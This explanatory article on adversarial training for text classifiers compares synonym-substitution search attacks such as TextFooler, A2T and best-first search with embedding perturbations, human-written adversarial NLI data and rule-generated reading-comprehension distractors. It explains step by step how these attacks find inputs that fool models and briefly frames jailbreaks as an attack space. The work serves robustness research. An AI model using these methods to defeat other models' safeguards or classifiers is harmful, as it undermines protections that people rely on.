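# Adversarial training for language models: adversarial text compared with embedding perturbations

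## Adversarial examples in text and the training objective

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that cause it to fail, in order to make it more reliable. These inputs, called adversarial examples, are ordinary inputs changed so that the model errs even though the correct answer stays the same. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) give the example of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It may get "Such an amazing movie!" right but "Such an extraordinary film" wrong, although any human reader would call both positive.

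For a language model, the altered training inputs can be real text produced by a person or a search program. They can also be slightly shifted embeddings, the numbers the model uses to represent words, which usually no longer match any text after the shift. Researchers have used both methods since the late 2010s and still disagree about which makes a model harder to fool.

### Tokens, embeddings, loss and gradient

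A language model computes with numbers, so a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its index in a fixed vocabulary. BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's text model BERT, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The indices are arbitrary, so tokens 4,000 and 4,001 may be unrelated. The model therefore looks up a vector for each index, called the token's embedding, which is typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the embeddings along with everything else in the model, and words with similar uses tend to end up with embeddings near one another.

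The loss measures how wrong the model's output is. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 and a probability of 0.40 gives 0.92. The gradient of the loss describes how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes when each number in the calculation changes slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and moves them a small step to reduce the loss. An attacker can keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and move the input to increase the loss. Burst (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, describes this as exactly the opposite of the movement that training makes.

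### From images to text

The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for photographs with changes so slight that people could hardly see them. In one series, a network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search for these changes with a single step along the gradient, which made it practical to produce fresh examples throughout training. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their kind of network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples without such training and 17.9% with it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many small steps instead of one (projected gradient descent,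 or PGD) and framed the procedure as a single optimisation problem. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks still correctly labelled more than 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of images in CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

Images suit small perturbations because pixel values are numbers that can be raised or lowered slightly. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore changes below that size. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why classifiers respond to them anyway. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum of the inputs shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The total shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large in an image with many pixels even though no pixel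 changes by more than ε.

A pixel in an image can change by an invisible 1/255, but the smallest possible edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character, which a reader can see. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) sort attacks on text by the unit they alter: characters (typing errors, extra punctuation), words (synonyms, insertions, deletions) or whole sentences (paraphrases, added sentences). A spell-checker catches many character-level attacks. Because edits to text are visible, a text attack must instead keep the correct answer the same, which is much harder to check than the size of a numerical change. The gradient is also much less useful for text. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out that an attacker can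 swap a letter in "robust" or substitute a near-synonym, but has no systematic way to guarantee that either edit raises the loss.

Someone therefore has to define which edits count. Ivgi and Berant do this with an attack space S(x), the set of changed versions of an input x that an attacker may use, all of which should keep x's label. A model is robust at x if it labels x correctly and gives every member of S(x) the same label. Any member that receives a different label is an adversarial example.

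Their attack space consists of synonym substitutions. Suppose a dictionary offers "extraordinary" and "incredible" for "amazing", and "film" and "picture" for "movie". Each of the two words then has three options, so the review has nine versions, counting the original. Altinisik and colleagues give the general count as (n+1)^m for m words with n substitutes each. Twenty words with four substitutes each yield about 95 trillion versions.

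Ivgi and Berant narrow the set further. They allow at most 10% of the words to change, rounded up. This permits one replacement in a four-word review, so their own illustration, which has two, would exceed the limit. They also filter substitutes by context, since "similar" can replace "like" in some sentences but makes no sense where "like" is a verb. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set different limits when they compared defences in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They allowed up to 50 synonyms per word, let an attacker change up to 30% of the words in short news items and 10% in long film reviews, and required a similarity score of at least 0.84 between the original and altered texts, computed by a separate sentence-encoding model. None of these thresholds follows from theory, and studies that set them differently measure somewhat different things, even on the same dataset.

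The scheme also applies to models that write answers. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) applies it to jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Here x is the harmful request and the error is a harmful reply. In one common type of attack, S(x) contains every prompt made up of the request followed by a string of tokens of a given length.

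### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the data as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here (x, y) is an input with its correct label, D is the data distribution, L is the loss, and N(x) is the neighbourhood of x, the set of all altered versions x′ for which the model should still predict y. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the x′ with the highest loss while θ is held fixed. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to reduce the loss on that x′.

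Suppose the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the original review, 0.80 for "Such an extraordinary movie!" and 0.40 for "Such an amazing film!". The losses are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.92. Ordinary training would use the loss on the original review, which is already so low that the model would barely change, whereas adversarial training uses the highest loss, 0.92. After an update to θ, a different version may have the highest loss, so it matters whether a method generates its examples once before training (offline augmentation) or keeps generating new ones during training (online augmentation).

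If the loss at the inner maximum is small for an input, no attack within N(x) can succeed against that input. Training does not provide this guarantee, because nobody can compute the maximum exactly for most neighbourhoods of interest. Instead, training uses the highest-loss version of the input that a limited search, or a limited number of gradient steps, finds.

Text-space and embedding-space training both fit this formula but define N(x) differently. Fu and Wang give both versions. In text-space training, N(x) is a set of texts such as S(x), and the inner step is a slow search through discrete alternatives. In embedding-space training, N(x) contains every sequence E(x) + δ, where E(x) is the sequence of embeddings that represents x and the shift δ moves each token's embedding by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Each embedding can therefore move continuously within a ball, so the gradient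 is useful again and PGD can carry out the inner step quickly.

*FreeLB* (2019), an embedding-space method for BERT-era models, calls the resulting points "virtual" adversarial examples. It uses them because a word's meaning depends on its context, and it was unclear how to replace words without changing the label unless people checked the results. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the same set-up to train GPT-2 Small, with a radius between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Its loss puts a weight of 0.2 or 0.5 on the shifted embeddings and the rest on unaltered text. Goodfellow and colleagues had also used a mixture, with equal weight on clean and adversarial images.

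Such a ball can easily contain no text other than the original. In BERT-tiny, the two closest tokens in the vocabulary are 0.030 apart, measured by the largest difference in any one coordinate. That is 30 times the radius of 0.001 used in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a work on proving properties of such models. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that after one gradient step on the embeddings, the nearest token at every position was still the original token in all six tasks. Much of the dispute over the two approaches is about whether training on points that correspond to no text can protect a model against real texts well outside the ball.

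Human-written adversarial data does not fit this scheme. People trying to make a model fail may reword an input, add a story around it or write something entirely new, and no rule fixes in advance what they may do. N(x) is therefore undefined, and there is no maximum to approximate. Fu and Wang represent this kind of attack on a language model by an "oracle", a human expert or an AI agent that takes in a harmful prompt and returns a rewritten one. Training can lower the loss on the prompts the oracle returned, but the formula does not cover the others it might have returned. A person also has to label the new text. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to a process in which the model selects new points to be labelled, with a rule that copies the label of a nearby point in place of a human labeller. That rule cannot be used here because a newly written text has no nearby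 point to copy from.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

If a model correctly labels 90 of 100 test reviews, its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then tries to alter each of those 90 so that the model mislabels it, and succeeds on 36. The model still labels the other 54 correctly, so its robust accuracy, also called accuracy under attack, is 54%. The attack success rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%.

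Some studies would report 36%, because they divide by all 100 reviews. Altinisik and colleagues define the rate as successful attacks over the number of samples. With this larger denominator, a poor model can look robust because it has fewer correct predictions for the attacker to change. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts only the correctly classified examples, so that clean accuracy does not distort the result. Li and colleagues divide by "all texts attempted", which evidently leaves out texts that the model already had wrong. For BERT on AG News, a set of news articles, they report a clean accuracy of 94.5%, an accuracy under attack of 19.1% and a success rate of 79.6%, with the synonym-search program TextFooler as the attacker. The drop of 75.4 points is about 80% of 94.5, whereas dividing by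 all the texts would give a success rate of about 75%.

Robust accuracy measured by searching is an upper bound on the true figure for the attack space, because one failing version proves that the model is not robust at x, and the search may miss it. How much this matters depends on the size of S(x). For the short film-review sentences in the SST-2 dataset, Ivgi and Berant estimate an average of about 28 versions per sentence, few enough to try them all. For the full-length reviews in the IMDB dataset, the estimate is 2.27 × 10^64.

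On IMDB, Ivgi and Berant ran several searches against the same BERT model, which had not been adversarially trained and had a clean accuracy of 93.4%. Each search could query the model up to 2,000 times per review.

| Search | Robust accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Random sampling from S(x) | 73.1% |
| TextFooler | 70.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 54.1% |
| Best-first search | 49.9% |
| Best-first search and TextFooler together | 41.2% |

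In the last row, a review counts as a failure if either search finds a successful attack. All rows use the same model and attack space, so random sampling alone would have overstated the model's robustness by at least 32 points. The 41.2% is also an upper bound on robustness. Ivgi and Berant also ran best-first search and TextFooler in TextFooler's original attack space, which has a larger dictionary and looser filters, with no cap on replacements or queries. The attacks then succeeded nearly 100% of the time, although that space also allows replacements that change a sentence's meaning.

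## The case for training on adversarial text found by search

An attacker who uses a language model's ordinary interface can only send it text, so researchers who favour text-space training argue that the training examples should also be texts, specifically ones on which the model fails. A real attacker could send any text that a search of the attack space finds, whereas a shifted embedding may not correspond to any text. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, call training on altered text the "vanilla" form of adversarial training and complain that hardly anyone had tested it properly.

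The approach also has practical advantages. Most search programs need only the probability the model gives each label, so they work even when the model's parameters are secret. People can read the examples and check the labels. Ivgi and Berant did not use the gradient to choose new words because doing so requires access to the inside of the model, can produce text whose correct label has changed, and cannot swap a word for one that the tokeniser splits into a different number of pieces. They also had doubts about certified training, which computes an upper bound on the loss that any attack could cause and trains the model to lower it. In a transformer, the many-layered design behind BERT and later language models, the bound grows looser with each layer until it is of little practical use.

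### How a search program finds a failure

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which the designers of several later attacks used as their yardstick. It works as follows:

1. **Rank the words by influence.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It leaves out very common words such as "the", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
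2. **Propose substitutes.** Starting with the most influential word, it looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of embeddings built so that synonyms lie close together.
3. **Filter for grammar and meaning.** It discards any substitute that is a different part of speech from the original word. It then puts each remaining one into the sentence and discards those that change the meaning too much, according to a separate sentence-encoding model.
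4. **Keep the most damaging change.** If one or more substitutes make the model err, the program returns the altered text closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that most lowers the probability of the correct label and goes on to the next word in the ranking.

In one example, TextFooler attacked the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an older type of neural network then mislabeled the review.

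Much of the attack's strength comes from the ranking in step 1. On MR, a set of single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues had it change the same share of words but pick them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The meaning filter weakens the attack slightly, since accuracy dropped to 6.2% without it. But in a sentence about animated faces, the unfiltered version replaced "expressive" with "diction", while the filtered one chose "affective".

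TextFooler takes its synonyms from a fixed list, regardless of the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, point out that it could replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor". Their own attack, BAE, hides the word and uses BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, to predict replacements. These suit the context but may reverse the meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in "the food was good", so BAE still needs a meaning filter. BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leaves the word visible to BERT, which keeps the suggestions closer to the original. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily predict "dog".

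Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, changed both the search and the choice of substitutes. Their attack, usually called PSO after particle swarm optimisation, uses HowNet, a database that describes the meanings of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units called sememes. One word can replace another if a sense of each is described by the same sememes. The program starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one random substitution. In each round, every copy may take words from its own best earlier version and from the best version found so far among all the copies, and may also change at random. The chance of a random change falls as more words differ from the original, and reaches zero once half of them do.

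The table sets these attacks beside A2T, which Yoo and Qi designed specifically for use in training.

| Attack | How it chooses words to change | Where substitutes come from | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Effect of deleting each word | Nearest words in a synonym embedding | Greedy |
| BERT-Attack | Effect of masking each word | BERT's predictions with the word visible | Greedy |
| BAE | Effect of deleting each word | BERT's predictions with the word hidden; can also insert words | Greedy |
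| PSO | At random, then by copying from better versions | Words with the same sememes | Swarm of 60 texts |
| A2T | Size of the loss gradient at each word | Nearest words in a synonym embedding | Greedy |

Attacks fast enough for testing a model can be far too slow for training one. Li and colleagues measured 16 seconds per IMDB review for BERT-Attack, 42 for TextFooler and 2,582 for an earlier genetic algorithm. At those speeds, one pass over IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would take about five days, twelve days and two years respectively.

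### What greedy search misses

A greedy search keeps the best change at each step and discards the alternatives, so it can miss adversarial examples. Ivgi and Berant illustrate this with a positive review, for which any version that gets a "positive" probability below 0.5 is an adversarial example. After one replacement, the two most promising versions have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.65, and greedy search keeps the one at 0.60. Two adversarial versions exist, at 0.40 and 0.45, but both build on the version at 0.65. Greedy search never undoes a replacement, so it cannot reach either one and returns no adversarial example.

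Best-first search keeps a list of every version it has scored and always continues from the one with the lowest probability. In the example, it also tries the 0.60 version first. When the versions built on that one all have probabilities above 0.65, the search goes back to the 0.65 version and finds the failure. Keeping the list takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

The program is limited mainly by how many times it may run the model. An average IMDB review has about 97 words with permitted substitutes, and each has 3.6 of them, so testing every possible single replacement takes roughly 350 runs. At that rate, a limit of 1,000 runs would be reached before the third step was finished. Ivgi and Berant's program, BFF, therefore splits each step in two, first choosing a position and then a substitute for it, which takes about 100 runs. TextFooler also chooses positions before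 substitutes, but it ranks the positions only once, on the original text, while BFF scores them again after every replacement. BFF can also try a replacement that looked poor at the start but has more effect on the model once other words have changed.

When the same weak search program is used for training and testing, the training set lacks the failures that the program misses, and the test doesn't detect them either.

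### Offline and online augmentation

In offline augmentation, researchers train a model in the usual way, attack it on each of its training examples while its parameters stay fixed, and train again on the original data plus the altered texts, which keep their original labels. The attack runs once per example, so even a slow one may be practical.

The researchers who designed the early attacks briefly tried training on the adversarial text they found, with modest results. After Jin and colleagues added the texts that had fooled BERT to its training data, its accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 4.0% to 8.3%. Li and colleagues used BERT-Attack on MNLI, a similar task with more varied text. Accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.1%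 to 84.6%. Both teams tested their models with the same attack that had produced the training examples. Yoo and Qi call improvement on such a test "hardly surprising" and recommend testing with other attacks.

Online augmentation runs the attack during training. In Ivgi and Berant's version, half of each batch consists of unaltered examples and the other half of adversarial ones, and the two halves count equally in the loss. To make each adversarial example, the program searches for the version of a text that is most damaging to the current model, and uses the best one it finds even if the model still labels it correctly. Training therefore keeps targeting the model's remaining weaknesses. This is much closer to the min-max objective than offline augmentation is, but the program has to attack every training example again in every epoch (one full pass through the data).

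### How A2T makes repeated attacks affordable

Yoo and Qi reduced the computation required in two ways. The first was to attack less often. A2T makes its adversarial examples at the start of each epoch instead of at every step, so the model being trained and the attacker's helper models also do not have to share GPU memory. It needs only enough successful attacks to equal 20% of the training set, or 4,000 for the 20,000 IMDB reviews they used. When an attack fails, the program skips that text and tries another. They trained the model for one ordinary epoch, then for three with adversarial examples, making a new set for each.

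A2T also takes less computation than TextFooler. To rank the words of a 200-word review, TextFooler runs the model about 200 times. A2T runs it once forwards and once backwards to get the gradient of the loss at every word's embedding, then ranks the words by the size of that gradient. The gradient only decides which words to try first, so the examples are still real text. A2T also looks up synonyms in a list prepared in advance and compares meanings with DistilBERT, a smaller model that needs about a tenth of the memory. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. The new ranking alone would have reduced the time to 8,760 seconds.

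The next table gives attack success rates against BERT after ordinary training and after A2T training. Yoo and Qi drew 1,000 test texts for each dataset and calculated the success rate by dividing successful attacks by all attacks. PWWS is another greedy attack, and it takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary.

| Attack used in the test | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
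| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |

A2T training made models much more robust to its own attack on all four datasets. On the long IMDB reviews, it also helped against every other attack, including PSO, which uses different substitutes and a different search. On the short texts of MR and SNLI, the benefit against other attacks mostly disappeared. PWWS still succeeded in 97.5% of its attacks on the A2T-trained model on SNLI, so claims that the method defends against other attacks should specify the dataset.

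Clean accuracy rose by up to half a point on three datasets and fell by 0.1 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi also trained with a variant of A2T that takes its substitute words from BERT, as BAE does. This lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 2.4 points on SNLI. They suspect that some of the substitutes changed the meaning of the text and so put wrong labels into the training data. They also offer some evidence of how A2T training works. After it, the vectors BERT computed for an original text and its altered version were closer together on average for all six attacks they examined.

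### Ivgi and Berant's comparison

To find out how much each part of the procedure contributes, Ivgi and Berant held the attack space fixed and varied how they chose training examples from it. They used SST-2, IMDB and a third dataset, BoolQ, which has 16,000 yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. They trained BERT on SST-2 and IMDB, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor to BERT, on BoolQ.

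A substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, could not make the text much less probable according to GPT-2, and had to keep the meaning of the surrounding 15 words similar. On BoolQ the attacker could change only the paragraph, and could not change content words there that also appeared in the question. These rules still allow a huge number of versions. The published estimate for an average IMDB review is about 10^64, but that seems to count every combination of the 97 replaceable words. The attacker could replace only 10% of the words, which is 25 words, and a rough calculation from the same averages gives about 10^37 versions within that limit. The published estimate for a BoolQ paragraph is about 10^25.

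Twenty-five graduate students in language processing labelled original texts, random versions and versions found by best-first search, to check that the altered texts kept their original labels. Each student saw only one version of any text.

| Dataset | Original | Random version | Best-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

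The students did about as well on random versions as on the originals, and 2 to 5.5 points worse on versions found by search. So some of the model's "failures" are probably texts whose correct answer has become unclear, but there are far too few of these to explain the drop in accuracy from 93% to 41% on IMDB.

During training, each search could run the model up to 1,000 times per example. The final test, which used best-first search and TextFooler together, allowed 2,000 runs. For the "random versions" in the table below, Ivgi and Berant sampled from the attack space without running the model and added the samples to the training data.

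| Added training examples | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| 1 random version each | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.5× |
| 4 random versions each | 83.6% | 57.0% | 58.4% | 4.5× |
| 8 random versions each | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8× |
| 12 random versions each | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 11.5× |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56× |
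| Best-first search, offline | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions, online | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249× |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58× |
| Best-first search, online | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

Online best-first search performed best on all three datasets, and on IMDB it nearly doubled robust accuracy. Clean accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.2% on IMDB and from 84.5% to 86.5% on BoolQ, and stayed within 0.2 points on SST-2. Ivgi and Berant also trained a model on shifted embeddings, which took far less compute but improved robustness less than online search on every dataset.

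But training took about 270 times as long on IMDB. Online TextFooler seems to offer a much better trade-off, since it took hardly longer on IMDB than the offline version and ended 18 points higher.

### Hardness, quantity or adaptation

Training on twelve random versions of each text, which requires no search, gave better robustness than training on one version found by offline best-first search on IMDB (60.1% against 54.3%) and BoolQ (63.0% against 62.3%), but not on SST-2 (84.2% against 84.6%). Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of offline augmentation with search "seems misguided". Only the IMDB gap is large enough to mean much, and the search result there comes from a single run because training took so long. The differences on BoolQ and SST-2 are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same method. However, the random method was about five times faster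 on IMDB, so it would be the better choice there even if the two methods were equally robust.

This comparison mixes the effect of harder examples with the effect of more examples, since the random method adds twelve per text and the search adds one. When each method added one, the harder examples from offline best-first search beat the random ones by 4 points on IMDB, 10 on BoolQ and 1 on SST-2. TextFooler's harder examples also helped on BoolQ, but on IMDB they did no better than a single random version.

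Using more examples can make up for their being less hard, but only up to a point. On IMDB, going from one random version to eight raised robust accuracy by more than 10 points, but going to twelve added nothing. Yoo and Qi also found no steady benefit from more examples. Attacking 20% of the IMDB training texts with A2T gave a more robust model than attacking higher shares. They also trained BERT on about the same number of new texts from two ordinary augmentation methods, neither of which searches for model failures. On IMDB, these methods reduced the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to about 30%, while A2T training reduced it to 12.7%. On MR, the augmentation methods made almost no difference.

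Adapting to the current model seems to matter most on IMDB, where the same best-first search gave 54.3% offline and 78.9% online. Part of that gap could come from variety, because the online model trained on a new version of each text in each of the three epochs, while the offline model trained on the same version three times. But going from one random version to four added less than 7 points on IMDB, so variety on that scale is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly 25 points.

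To isolate the effect of adaptation, Ivgi and Berant also compared offline and online training without a guided search. They trained on the most damaging of 1,000 random versions of each text, then attacked both models with best-first search alone. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 52.9% for the offline model and 68.5% for the online model. On BoolQ, it was almost the same, at 59.4% and 60.1%. (The 60.1% conflicts with the 66.0% in the table above. That test also used TextFooler, and adding a second attacker can only lower accuracy, so one of the two numbers must be wrong or come from a different run.) When best-first search generated the training examples, going online gained about 6 points on BoolQ. For BoolQ, then, finding hard examples appears to matter at least as much as updating them during training.

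On SST-2, all the methods ended within 2 points of each other. This makes sense if an average sentence has only 28 versions, because twelve random draws already cover a good part of them.

Yoo and Qi's results suggest why examples made against an old model become less useful. They collected 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT model on IMDB, and the A2T-trained model labelled 94% of them correctly. Yet when they ran TextFooler again, this time against the A2T-trained model, it succeeded 66% of the time. An offline method stops after the first round of examples, so it never trains on these new failures. Random versions are not made against any particular model, so they do not go out of date in the same way, which may be why a dozen of them can match or beat one carefully chosen example.

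The quality of the search still matters when training is online. On IMDB, Ivgi and Berant's model trained online with TextFooler had a robust accuracy of 84.2% against TextFooler but only 69.7% against best-first search. Their model trained online with best-first search scored 84.9% and 79.0% on the same tests, so it was at least as robust to TextFooler as the model trained with TextFooler. It also scored 81.9% against a genetic algorithm that was not used to train either model, compared with 54.1% for ordinary BERT.

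All of those attackers chose from the same synonyms under the same limits. Ivgi and Berant did not test their models against BAE or BERT-Attack, which generate their own substitutes and so do not fit into a fixed attack space. They also left open whether robustness in one space carries over to another. Yoo and Qi tested against attackers that used other substitutes, and their results suggest that robustness carries over fairly well on long reviews but hardly at all on short sentences.

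## The case for training on hard examples written by people

A search program can find only the failures that its word list and filters allow, but a person trying to fool a model can use an idiom, simple arithmetic or a fact that the text leaves out. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to do this for natural language inference, the task behind SNLI and MNLI. The model reads a passage and labels a second text, the hypothesis, as definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One passage described a Mexican journalist's career before his assassination, and the writer's hypothesis was "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." This follows from the passage, but BERT labelled it neutral, and the writer guessed that the phrase "laid waste" had caused the error.

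An expert annotator sorted 500 of these failures from each of three rounds of writing by type. On average, 58% needed outside facts or extra reasoning, 27% involved numbers or quantities, and 22% depended on word meanings such as synonyms and antonyms (one example could belong to several groups). A search that swaps words for synonyms would probably have missed most of these failures.

People can also check the label, whereas a program that swaps words copies the original one. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI*, the model disagreed with the writer on 16.6% of the hypotheses, but other people confirmed the writer's label for only about half of these (8.1% of the total). Without that check, the rest would have looked like model errors.

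Having people write examples to fool a model is slow and expensive. Researchers can get hard examples more cheaply by using rules to generate ones that expose a known weakness, or by selecting the examples in an existing dataset that are hardest for a model.

### The collection loop

Nie and colleagues collected their data as follows:

1. A writer receives a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit.
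2. The writer sees what probability the current model gives each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
3. When the model is wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed, and two other people judge the hypothesis. A third person settles disagreements, and the researchers discard examples on which the writer and the judges still disagree.
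4. The researchers train a new model on everything collected so far, and the next round begins against that model.

Writers earned a bonus each time they were confirmed to have fooled the model. The training data also includes their failed attempts, which nobody checked, while the test sets contain only confirmed successes. This is in effect a very slow form of online augmentation, because the model they were trying to fool was updated only twice over the three rounds.

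In round 1, writers tried to fool BERT-large. In rounds 2 and 3, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model picked at random from a group each time, so that they could not exploit the quirks of a single model. Round 3 also added news, fiction, debate transcripts and how-to guides to the Wikipedia passages. The share of hypotheses confirmed to have fooled the model fell from 18% in round 1 to 8% in round 2 and 9% in round 3, and the average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Some of that improvement comes from the change to RoBERTa, which was already a stronger model.

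The table shows how BERT's accuracy changed as its training data grew. Guessing would score 33% on each of the three adversarial tests. The first score is zero because the round 1 test contains only hypotheses that this model got wrong.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
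| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
| Plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

Training on each round of data helped a lot on that round's test and much less on the next. Even after training on two rounds, BERT did no better than guessing on the third. The later tests are very hard because they contain only hypotheses that fooled RoBERTa, but the pattern still suggests that writers moved on to failures the earlier data did not cover.

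Adversarial examples can improve accuracy even when the training set stays the same size. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with the same amount of adversarial data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 1 development set rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, with no loss on SNLI or MNLI.

It is less clear what the models learned. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 48.9% and 44.4% on the round 2 and round 3 tests, while a version given only the hypotheses, without the passages, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues take this small difference as a sign of how difficult the tests are. But the hypothesis-only version had scored 29.4% and 32.2% when trained without the adversarial data, so a model could make most of the gain on these rounds without the passages. That gain could have come from writers' habits, such as using more negation in contradictions. To guard against this, the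 researchers kept some writers' work out of the training data. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on the test examples from those writers and 53.7% overall. The small gap suggests that it did not rely much on particular writers' styles, though it could still have learned habits that most writers share.

A fairer test uses examples that nobody wrote to fool these models. On "stress tests" generated by rules, adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. On spelling errors, negation, length and word overlap, accuracy changed by half a point or less. Writers had used numbers heavily in the first two rounds, so the data seems to have helped mainly with the kinds of problem it contained.

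### Challenge sets built by rule

A model trained on adversarial examples can learn the habits of whoever made them, and this danger is easiest to see when the maker is a program. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a stretch of the paragraph. They ended each paragraph with a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it.

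A program writes each distracting sentence by replacing nouns and adjectives in the question with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. It then picks a fake answer of the right type and uses about 50 rules to combine it with the altered question into a statement. For example, it turns "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." In the full attack, people correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

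A synonym attack exploits a model's sensitivity to changes that do not matter, while distractors exploit its failure to respond to a difference that does. Distractors reduced the average F1 score of sixteen models from 75.4% to 36.4%. F1 measures the overlap in words between a model's answer and the correct one.

Jia and Liang then trained one of the models, BiDAF, from scratch on the original data plus uncorrected distractors. They tested it against the same attack and a modified one that put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers.

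| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| Same attack | 34.8% | 70.4% |
| Modified attack | 34.3% | 39.2% |

The third row suggests that the model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers, although the retraining looks successful on the first two rows alone. The modified distractors would be no harder for a human reader than the originals, so the model had not learned to tell relevant sentences from irrelevant ones.

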